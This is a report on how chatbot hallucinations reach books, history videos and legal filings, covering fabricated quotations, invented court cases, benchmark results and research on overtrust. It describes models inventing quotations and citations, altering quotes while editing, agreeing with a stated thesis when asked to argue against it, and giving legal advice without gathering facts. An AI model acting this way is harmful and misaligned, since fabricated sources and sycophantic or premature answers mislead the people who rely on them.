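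Other quotations were partly right, which makes them harder to catch. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, said the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science, recognised only the first half of his quotation. He thought the second half fitted his work and would have been acceptable as a paraphrase.

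The newspaper found more than half a dozen bad quotations in the sections it reviewed. Rosenbaum later counted 26 in the whole book. In *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, Harbinger (2026) gives a figure of about 20 fabricated quotations. The two figures may be compatible if the 26 include real quotations attributed to the wrong source.

All of them got through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Harbinger says about 30 people worked on the book. Rosenbaum says crude errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere and false reference numbers for academic papers, were easy to spot, while errors that read well survived. This fits the evidence, because editors could learn that Swisher never wrote the sentence about the mirror only by looking for the original or asking her.

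Rosenbaum's account of the quotations' origin is less convincing. He writes that the AI "fixed" some quotes during editing to improve them. A chatbot asked to polish a chapter may well reword a quotation in it. This could explain McIntyre's quotation, which is half genuine, but it is a poor explanation for Swisher's, since she recognised none of it. In his first statement to the newspaper, Rosenbaum said he had used the two chatbots for research as well as for writing and editing. Some of the quotations may therefore have been false from the start, though only his drafts and chat records could settle the question.

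Rosenbaum knew about the problem before the book came out, because he had been catching hallucinations while he wrote it. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, Lasica's article for the book's release day, describes him as using AI daily "with a journalist's skeptical eye".

He admitted the errors within about a day, took responsibility and promised corrections. Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped an episode it had recorded. He then paid for a page-by-page check and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her by text message. However, in the same October 2026 essay he reports asking ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he quotes its reply, crediting it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The reply is model-generated text, not a statement of the company's position.

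### History videos

Errors can enter a history video made with AI in at least two ways. A chatbot may supply the research or narration and make the kinds of mistakes already described. A separate program draws the pictures from a written description and has to invent any details the description leaves out, such as the windows and cutlery. Critics of these videos often treat both kinds of error together, although a wrong picture doesn't show that the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

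The BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous'*, from early 2025, gives the clearest account of how video makers work. It interviews two men who make short videos in which the viewer seems to wake up in the past. One of them, a 27-year-old Norwegian called Hogne, asks ChatGPT what people and places looked like in a given period. He then generates an image and revises it with the software until it looks right, which takes about eight hours per video. His most popular one, set during the Black Death, had 53 million views.

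The historian Amy Boyington pointed out that the medieval town in one of Hogne's videos has large glazed windows and a railway track. The railway almost certainly came from the picture generator, since ChatGPT is unlikely to have recommended one for the 1300s. In another video, set in ancient Egypt, a teacher reads hieroglyphs in the wrong direction. Hogne told the BBC that he tries to catch mistakes, but "I am not a history expert so I don't always see the error". He was considering adding links to his sources.

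The other maker, Dan, reads documents and watches videos about a period before he starts. His film of Pompeii nevertheless shows lava everywhere as Vesuvius begins to erupt. The archaeologist Hannah Platts noted that this contradicts Pliny the Younger's eyewitness account. She also found stemmed wine glasses, pepper mills and a modern bread roll in the film, although carbonised loaves from the real town survive. Dan replied that the videos are artistic interpretations and that he labels them all as AI-made. A maker needs to know in advance which details matter because, as Dan explained, the software will "get creative" unless he specifies every detail.

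By 2026, AI-generated pictures had improved so much that many viewers mistook the AI-generated presenter of *Chloe VS History* for a real woman. The series, made by a man, casts her as a time traveller and had gathered millions of views from about 30 videos. Fake History Hunter, a blogger who specialises in popular myths about the past, watched a few of them for *AI review*, judged the series much better than most of its kind, and could see that somebody had done research.

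The errors listed in the review are again in the pictures and settings. Tudor London is shown as muddy and full of people in drab rags, although the city had its streets cleaned and people liked dyed cloth. Executioners wear masks, although real ones usually didn't. In London in 1348, Chloe meets a plague doctor in a beaked mask, an outfit that dates from the 17th century and was rare even then. That last mistake could equally have come from the script, because a person or a chatbot may have asked for a plague doctor.

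The German broadcaster DW quotes an explanation for such clichés, which is that AI pictures look plausible because they match what viewers expect, not because they are accurate. Films and novels have placed the beaked mask in the Middle Ages for so long that a correct picture might look wrong to many people.

Videos with hours of narration depend much more on the script. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes channels such as Sleepless Historian and History Before Sleep, whose videos often run for more than three hours. The reporter found them when one woke him at about three in the morning. The synthetic narration went from Anne Boleyn's immortality to a long screech, then straight to the American colonies in the early 1770s. The video had 2.3 million views. It seems unlikely that anyone had listened to the whole video before uploading it.

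Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media that the narration in AI history videos is inaccurate as well as the pictures. He thinks the videos repeat what is already on the internet and so present a very simplified past. He works from academic books and journals, many of them offline, and a video can take him six months. Kelly isn't neutral, since he competes with these channels for viewers, and his complaint is general. The documented mistakes in AI history videos are mostly visual, perhaps partly because a railway in a medieval street is obvious at a glance, while checking three hours of narration takes days.

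### Where models go wrong on history questions

Published cases can't show which historical questions are most likely to produce a false answer, but researchers have tested this directly since 2024. That year, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned part of Seshat, a scholarly databank, into a test covering 600 past societies (*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, 2024). Each question asks whether a feature was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a named society at a given time (Stanford AIMS Lab, *HiST-LLM* page).

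*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between 33.6% and 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives higher figures, about 53% for GPT-4 Turbo and for one of Meta's Llama models. The lower scores are probably due to Hauser and colleagues' use of balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the four possible answers. For example, if "present" is correct for 60% of questions, a model that always replies "present" has a plain accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0% + 0% + 0%)/4 = 25%, the same as random guessing.

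The test is also severe in giving no credit to a model that replies "absent" when the databank has "inferred absent", a difference that would hardly matter to a video maker. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, fairly summarized the models in PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert level global history knowledge* as great for basic facts but not yet up to doctoral-level research. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute, also noted the models' regional biases in its own account of the study.

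Those models are long out of date, and the newest ones do well on school examinations. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving examination in history for 2023, 2024 and 2025. An experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average human candidate scored 44.1%. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

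The models lost few marks, but nearly all did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Scores varied most on the twentieth century, including Poland's communist period. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored only 69.4% on questions where the source material was text alone.

The models had particular trouble with dates and sequence. One question gave extracts from three documents and asked which was the oldest. The models recognised the documents, but several could not put them in order. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 succeeded once. The other four scored zero every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest overall score. In other answers, models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period.

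Trzoss and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which a model treats a source as a plain description of the world and ignores who wrote it and when. On one question about chronological order, six of the eight models made this mistake in every attempt, comparing what the sources described instead of considering the authors' circumstances. This matters even for people who supply their own documents. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, rightly distinguishes that practice from asking a model to recall facts.

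The examination also included essays, some of which required an argument against a stated thesis. Models tended to agree with the thesis. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two-thirds of its attempts, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it correctly in 77.8%. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. Even under an official marking scheme, a fluent essay could miss the point of the task and lose almost no marks, and a podcaster with no training in history is unlikely to judge more strictly.

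Models do worse on harder tests than on the examination. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five benchmarks of historical ability and finds that performance falls sharply when researchers remove questions that the models may have seen in training, when the subject moves from Western to world history, and when open questions replace multiple choice. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests measure breadth of knowledge or vocabulary rather than the weighing of evidence. They built 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations, with an average of about 27 marking criteria each.

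People also disagree about history for political reasons, and the wording of a question can then influence which version a model gives. *Preserving Historical Truth* covers 500 contested events in 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that distorts or omits established facts. The researchers asked about every event in 11 ways. The rate of revisionist answers varied with the model, the country and the type of prompt. The models tested were medium-sized, so the leading chatbots may do better.

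Makers of videos and popular books often want a chatbot to supply the voice of a person from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, using real texts from the period for comparison. No model was fully persuasive. Models were worse at writing a convincing passage than at picking one out, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, could usually detect the weakness of their own attempts. A maker could therefore ask such a model whether a line of dialogue suits 1880 and perhaps get a useful answer. That answer would not show whether anyone said the line in 1880, since even a line in perfect period style may be as invented as Swisher's mirror.

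## False legal answers relied on by people without legal training

A chatbot can state a real law accurately and still give the wrong answer for the person who asked. Unlike the question of whether medieval executioners wore masks, many legal questions have different correct answers for different people. The time a tenant has to object to an eviction, for example, depends on where the tenant lives, when the landlord gave notice and what kind of tenancy it is.

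### Where, when and to whom a law applies

A law applies only within its jurisdiction, the territory over which a legislature or court has authority. If the user doesn't name a place, the chatbot has to ask for one, hedge or assume. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A reply that states one deadline without naming a state or statute may repeat a real rule that doesn't cover the tenant's home. The paper's model answer explains what the deadline depends on. The paper also marks down a flat refusal to discuss housing law, because the chatbot could have said something useful.

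Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models assume when the prompt doesn't name one. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese. When an added instruction demanded one direct answer, 74.5% of the English replies assumed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese replies assumed China's. Without that instruction, the English replies were often general or compared several countries. A user in Leeds who adds "just give me a straight answer" may therefore remove the only sign that the answer depends on the country. Real questions usually contain more clues, such as a mention of pounds or a council, so the problem is probably less common in everyday use than these percentages suggest. Still, Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season of accountants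 correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

Chatbot answers can also be false because the law has changed. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a termination because of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes this change in one of its 312 test questions. In the question, a tenant emails an objection in February 2025, and the landlord rejects it because it has no handwritten signature. An answer based only on the old rule will support the landlord, and a tenant who believes it may give up a valid objection.

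Applying current law can also give the wrong answer if the law changed after the events in question. Another of their questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge was available to decide. The order was unlawful, and an August 2017 change that lets police give such orders themselves doesn't make it lawful.

On 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time without web search and 47% with it. Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 24% to 63%. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so 40% is no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied the version of the statute in force on the relevant date, both models scored between 83% and 87%. The researchers tested newer models on questions that depended on older law.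 Web search raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35% to 64% but lowered ChatGPT-5.2's from 50% to 47%. The scores without search may slightly understate the models' ability, because the instructions told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, and without search there were none. Still, a user who assumes that web search makes the answer up to date is taking a risk.

The law can treat citizens and visitors, tenants and lodgers, or employees and contractors differently, so lawyers ask clients about their circumstances. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys each read ten conversations between chatbots and simulated users with problems taken from real court cases. They found that the chatbots often failed to ask such questions. In immigration conversations, the chatbots did not learn enough about the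 user's situation, and some steps they suggested could have drawn the attention of officials seeking to deport the user. They did not ask users who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although one attorney said that clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious.

In the foreclosure conversations, the user asked how to stop the forced sale of a home, and several chatbots suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that the first step was to look at the owner's finances to find out whether halting the sale would help, since delay benefits only some people, such as an owner who could use the time to sell for a higher price.

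When a chatbot did ask an immigrant about visa overstays and arrests, the immigration attorney called that dangerous too, because what a user types into a chatbot lacks the confidentiality that covers what a client tells a lawyer.

Finally, a judgment may no longer stand because a later court has overruled it, abandoning its rule, or because a court has vacated it, cancelling the decision. Internet Cases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* describes a bankrupt man without a lawyer who admitted that AI had supplied his arguments and citations. One of his cases did not exist, another contained nothing like what he claimed, and a third was real but had been vacated. The last error is the easiest for a layperson to miss, since a search for the case name turns up a genuine judgment.

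Language models sometimes miss that a later case has overruled an earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested them on 236 pairs of such cases. The best models were right about 80% of the time, and all of them did worse on older cases.

### Two travellers

In August 2025 Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, missed a flight to Puerto Rico after relying on ChatGPT's answer that she didn't need a visa, and posted a tearful video from the airport. The answer was correct, because Puerto Rico is a US territory and Spanish citizens can make short visits to the United States without a visa. But they need an electronic travel authorisation, known as an ESTA, before they board, and she didn't have one.

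Caldass's question was reasonable and the answer was correct, but it left out the authorisation she needed, just as the made-up reply about pardoning a brother left out state crimes. A travel agent would have taken "Do I need a visa?" to mean "What do I need to get in?" The full conversation isn't public, so the chatbot may have mentioned the authorisation elsewhere and she may have overlooked it.

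Mark Pollard, an Australian author, had to give up a trip to Chile the same year. ChatGPT had told him he didn't need a visa, but Australians do. The answer would have been right for a British traveller, so the mistake was about which nationalities need a visa.

Both acted on the answer and then told the public what had happened, which is why their cases are known. Neither published the false answer as fact. A creator who explains a visa rule wrongly in a video is much less likely to find out about the mistake, because the person turned away is a viewer, perhaps months later, who may not remember where the information came from.

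### Invented cases in court

Courts leave better records, because opponents have a reason to check each other's filings and judges explain their decisions in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One of the best known concerns Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. He used Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to look for helpful precedents and sent his lawyer, David Schwartz, three that did not exist. Schwartz put them in a court filing.

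Another of Cohen's lawyers, Danya Perry, discovered the problem and told the court. Cohen said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine". In March 2024 Judge Jesse Furman called the episode embarrassing but did not punish Cohen, because he could expect his lawyer to check the cases. Furman also denied the request.

Cohen is an odd example of a layperson, because he had been a lawyer for years before he lost his licence to practise. Charlotin lists him as a self-represented litigant, although a lawyer filed the citations. Legal training was not enough to stop either of them from relying on false citations.

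In *Kruse v. Karlen*, decided in Missouri in February 2024, the appellant, Karlen, represented himself. His brief cited 24 cases, of which 22 were fictitious and the other two did not support his argument. It also misstated several Missouri laws. Karlen said he had hired an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, to prepare his papers cheaply, and that the consultant had used AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay his opponent $10,000 towards the cost of fighting it.

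Catherine Harber, who was appealing against a British tax penalty in 2023, gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. All nine were fake. Some resembled real cases, but the taxpayer had lost the real ones. The summaries contained American spellings, which a British lawyer might have noticed. The tribunal accepted that Harber didn't know the cases were invented or how to check them, and it did not penalise her for citing them. It dismissed her appeal for other reasons.

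Karlen, Harber and Cohen's lawyer each relied on research that someone else gave them. Warnings to be careful with chatbots would not have helped Karlen or Harber much, because they may not have seen a chatbot's answer.

Paul Kimmel was defending himself in a federal lawsuit in Michigan, *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*. In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou warned him that one of his filings had the kind of faulty citations typical of AI and told him he must check his citations in future. By November, he had submitted new filings with dozens more false or misrepresented cases. The judge fined him $100 for each of 29 false citations, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* reproduces at length. She will double the rate each time she has to address the issue again.

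Kimmel denied using AI. In a letter that contained further misleading citations, he blamed editing slips and secondary summaries that he had mistaken for judgments. The judge did not find this credible, but she did not decide whether he had used AI. She reasoned that she didn't need to, because inventing the cases himself would be worse than carelessness with a chatbot. *Lothamer* is therefore strong evidence that a warning can fail, but weaker evidence about chatbots.

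### What Charlotin's database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total, 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though the figure will probably rise because decisions often reach the database late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

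In July, Langham (2026) used the same database in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* to count 11 US cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 so far for 2026, and described the growth as rapid acceleration. That was a fair description of the yearly totals, but such totals can keep rising for some time after the quarterly numbers have started to fall.

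Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found that 885 of its 1,492 US entries, or 59%, involved self-represented litigants. That share has hardly changed: Langham's figures put it at 59% for 2025 and 61% for the first seven months of 2026. Lawyers accounted for 587 of the entries Vaquill AI counted, so legal training alone does not prevent these errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such incident to become famous, two New York lawyers cited cases in 2023 that ChatGPT had made up.

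Self-represented people bring far fewer than three in five federal lawsuits. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports on a study of 4.5 million federal civil cases in which their share of new suits rose from 11% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. They therefore appear in the database more often than their share of federal suits would suggest. But the database also includes state courts, where many more people go without a lawyer, and the comparison can't show how much more error-prone they are.

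Charlotin acknowledges that the database is incomplete. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed, and those that an opponent spotted in a case that settled before any ruling. It also omits people who read a wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer and never went to court, who may well be the largest group. Its coverage is much stronger for the US, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 cases by October 2026, including suspected ones.

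The database also includes cases that did not end in punishment. By Langham's count, courts had imposed fines in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 and 58 of the 668 from 2026, and many of the others ended with a warning. The database provides little information about which chatbots were responsible, because most entries for US lawyers list the tool as implied or unidentified.

Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The number is indeed small compared with the number of lawsuits written with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That share is an estimate,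 because AI is difficult to detect in legal documents. But the database mainly records mistakes that a judge can confirm by looking up a name. As models invent fewer cases, courts could see fewer fakes while people continue to lose rights because the answers they rely on omit conditions or use outdated rules.

### How often legal answers are wrong

The best-known error rates come from a 2024 Stanford study of three models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which resembles what people use today. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* describes how researchers asked each model more than 200,000 questions about US court cases, ranging from who wrote an opinion to whether two cases conflict. The models did worse on more complex questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the range as 58% false answers for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, but Stanford's own later summary of the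 study puts the top of the range at 82%.

The second Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), put over 200 questions to products that are sold to lawyers and search a legal database before they reply. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, Lexis+ AI gave false information more than 17% of the time and Westlaw more than 34%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, was about as likely as Lexis+ AI to give a false answer, but more than 60% of its replies were incomplete, so fewer than a quarter can have been fully right.

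These products made fewer errors than GPT-4, but the gap between them and ordinary chatbots soon narrowed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialised tools on 200 US legal research questions typical of private practice, and counted an answer as accurate only if it contained no errors. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialised tools between 78% and 81%. About one in five answers from each product therefore contained an error.

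LLRX also describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students using a tool that searched legal sources made about as many false claims as those working without AI. Those using o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that did not search legal sources, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Access to sources seems to have mattered more for accuracy than the quality of reasoning, at least with models of that time.

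Ordinary chatbots improved over two years in a smaller test by SCOTUSblog, a news site about the US Supreme Court. In 2023 it asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the court, and ChatGPT got 21 right. In March 2025 SCOTUSblog repeated the questions with three newer models in *We’re not there to provide entertainment. We’re there to decide cases*. GPT-4o got 29 right, o3-mini 36 and o1 45. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 included the false claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, when she was in the majority. In 2025 one of the newer models corrected a reviewer who tried to lead it into the same error.

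The article takes its title from a remark that GPT-4o falsely attributed to Chief Justice John Roberts. The question was why the court bans cameras, and GPT-4o supported its answer with several quotations that nobody had requested. It wrote the longest answers of the three models tested and got the fewest right, partly because it added unrequested details that were false. However, only GPT-4o's answer correctly included the ethics code that the court had recently adopted. The top-scoring model, o1, answered that no such code existed, which had been true until shortly before. The test used one reviewer and 50 questions that had been online for two years, so the general pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages.

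Nearly all these tests use questions written by people who know the law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared how eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering performed for different kinds of users. Questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of officials or ordinary citizens, and questions containing a false assumption had particularly poor results. This supports the suggestion in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that people who describe a problem in everyday words or start from a popular legal myth will get more false answers. A score of 80% on questions from private practice therefore probably overstates the accuracy a tenant without legal training would get.

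The largest test of 2026, by Escher and colleagues, measured how often models gave personal legal advice, but not whether the advice was correct. American states generally let anyone explain the law but let only licensed lawyers advise on a particular person's situation. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions on this boundary into conversations and ran them through 23 models, some dating from 2023. Of 26,910 replies, 58.4% contained the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers. This is not an error rate, since some of the advice may have been excellent. The share ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave more advice. Another language model classified the replies, and it agreed with the human labellers less well than they agreed with each other.

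The increase partly reflects company policy. In its 2023 guidelines, Anthropic told its models to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 from the previous October, though the two also differ in size and ability. Across all 23 models, 81% of replies still suggested getting help from a lawyer or other expert. That share fell as a conversation went on, dropping by about 13 points by the second question for a typical model. A person who asks several questions in a row may stop seeing the advice to get help just as the answers become more specific.

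The findings on quality come from the four attorneys and their 40 conversations, in which they found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. One model drafted a threat to report an insurer to the regulator, which an attorney said could count as extortion. Another, from 2023, told users to submit documents that don't exist. The sample is small and mixes old and new models, and the attorneys were judging a service that competes with their own. But their main complaint was that chatbots answer before they have the facts, and better recall of case law would not fix that.

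### People who won

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal help would otherwise have none. In October 2025 NBC News reported on people who had successfully represented themselves with a chatbot's help. Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had a lawyer when she lost her eviction case at trial. She then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to look for procedural errors and draft her filings. After several months she got the eviction notice overturned, which saved her about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. Staci Dennett, who runs a business in New Mexico, told ChatGPT to tear her arguments apart as a Harvard law professor would, and negotiated a debt settlement.

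These are real benefits, and White's is hard to dismiss because the lawyer had already tried and failed. Still, the comparison isn't exact, since an appeal raises different questions from a trial. Dennett's method also suits a chatbot better than asking it for precedents. A precedent that doesn't exist is worthless however well it fits, but a criticism of a draft can be wrong in some details and still be useful if it points to a weakness that she can see for herself.

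Judges have noticed improvements too. Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* that she had seen better pleadings from self-represented people and better-informed replies to requests for dismissal. She also recalled a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited cases that did not exist. Escher and colleagues accept that AI can help where the goal and the procedure are simple, such as clearing an old criminal record.

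Nobody knows how typical White and Dennett are. News reports overrepresent surprising victories, Charlotin's database overrepresents conspicuous failures, and neither shows how many people used a chatbot and had an ordinary result. Escher and colleagues cite research on federal courts as evidence that litigants who draft their documents with AI do worse. The AI may have harmed their cases, or people with weak claims, whom lawyers had turned away, may have been the most likely to use it. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison is between using AI and having no help, and Escher and colleagues consider the evidence on that unclear.

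## How an unchecked answer gets published and returns as a source

People rarely publish a chatbot's answer in one step. A video maker who asks about presidential pardons copies a sentence or two into her notes, writes a script from them a few days later, then records and uploads it. The easiest time to check a claim is when she copies it, because any links are still beside it and nothing in the script depends on it yet. By the time she is drafting, the claim is one line among dozens, and she may not remember whether it came from a chatbot or a book. An editor who sees only the finished script knows even less about where the claim came from, which helps explain how Rosenbaum's false quotations survived five editorial rounds.

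### Research under time pressure

Hank Green, who has made educational YouTube videos for almost twenty years, gave a frank account of such work in August 2026, after a video from 29 July in which he said "I appreciate the pushback". *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026) explains that chatbots often produce this phrase when a user corrects them, and that many viewers concluded Green was reading an AI-written script. Green replied that he had ad-libbed the line in response to his guest.

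The dispute was about that phrase and about how much Green relied on ChatGPT. The coverage identifies no false statement that passed from ChatGPT into one of his videos, but it does identify one error in an AI-generated graphic. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) reports that the graphic, in his 22 July video about stars, got the maths wrong on how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. Green said he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and he cut that part of the video. A check would have taken a minute, since volume grows with the cube of the radius, so doubling the radius gives eight times the volume.

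Rogelberg's *‘I’m mortified’* (2026) reports that Green wrote he had been relying "too heavily on AI as a research aid". He had been "under a ton of pressure" to produce the July video. ChatGPT quickly found him papers he hadn't known about, but he felt that it left him less free to find his own way into a subject. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) quotes him saying he used AI "to locate papers and other resources". That is one of the safer uses of a chatbot, if the person then reads the papers. More worryingly, Green admitted that he had been moving so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". Someone who can't tell which lines of a script began as a chatbot's summary can't go back and check them.

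The science communicators interviewed for Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* were much warier of letting AI write for the public than of using it for research. Green's audience seems to have felt the same way, since a phrase set off the complaints. But a script written entirely in its author's own words can still contain a false claim from a chatbot, such as a wrong date, that viewers can't detect from the wording.

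On 7 August Green published a policy that covers both problems. Chris Hall's article for the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), reproduces its five rules. Three keep language models out of his scripts, reserve the main idea of each video for a human, and ban AI images and music. Under the other two, Green will never trust a model's output as a source, and his educational videos will link to primary sources. The rule on links is more useful because it forces him to find each document and lets viewers open it. It would expose an invented citation immediately, but would catch a misdescribed source only if he or a viewer read the document. Neither YouTube nor any regulator requires such links, though Hall notes that another YouTuber, Johnny Harris, also began to provide them after fellow creators fact-checked his videos.

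People can publish unchecked claims without a chatbot's help, as some coverage of Green shows. Hall states as fact that Green left AI phrasing in a script and read it aloud, which Green denies. Scientific American states just as definitely that the line "wasn't even the work of a chatbot". Plagiarism Today is more careful and points out that a typical chatbot phrase doesn't prove where a sentence came from.

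### A placeholder that disappeared

Jeff Hancock is a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, so he was better placed than a non-expert to spot false citations. In 2024, Minnesota hired him as an expert witness to defend its law against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). His written declaration to the court cited two academic articles that did not exist.

Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes Hancock's explanation at length. He outlined his points in Microsoft Word and typed "[cite]" wherever he needed to add a reference later. He then pasted some of the points into GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, and asked for a short paragraph. GPT-4o apparently treated "[cite]" as an instruction and replaced it with an invented reference. Hancock pasted the paragraph back into Word and edited the substance. He relied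 on the "[cite]" notes to show him where references were missing, and in two places they were gone. He couldn't remember his exact prompts, so this account is only a plausible reconstruction.

Hancock's system could show him where a reference was missing, but it couldn't detect a false one, so it worked only as long as nobody and nothing else could fill the gap. He had real articles that supported both claims, including one he had co-written, so he would probably have noticed the two false references if he had read them slowly. A podcaster with the same paragraph would have had to look the references up. Techdirt's writer, who knows and likes Hancock, believed his account but considered the mistake unacceptable in a court filing. The judge excluded the declaration in January 2025.

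Green worried that AI had shaped what he learned about a subject. Hancock already knew his subject, and the false references entered his text while he was drafting. A creator who uses chatbots only for research, or only for drafting, therefore still needs to check the final text against the sources.

### What readers notice

A reader might catch an error that the creator missed. Researchers have tested how well people judge chatbot answers, mostly with trivia and general-knowledge questions.

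Fluency is hard to study on its own because chatbots write nearly everything fluently, but researchers can vary the length of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The models are old, but the finding is about how people judge answers, which has changed less. People estimated accuracy better when the researchers adjusted the wording to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that less likely answers expressed more doubt.

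Chatbots' expressions of certainty are a poor guide to accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in five languages and told it to express how sure it was. About 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. People rely less on answers that begin "I think" and most on plain statements with no sign of confidence or doubt. Models rarely include such signs unless asked, so a sentence such as "Woodrow Wilson pardoned his brother-in-law" is worded in the way people trust most.

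Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links also increased trust in an answer, and that invented or broken links did so as much as valid ones. Their randomised experiment had 4,927 participants, chosen to represent US adults, who read answers about subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, although graduates trusted AI search more in general. Colouring parts of an answer to show how confident the model was lowered trust, even when some of the colouring indicated high confidence, so companies have little commercial reason to display uncertainty.

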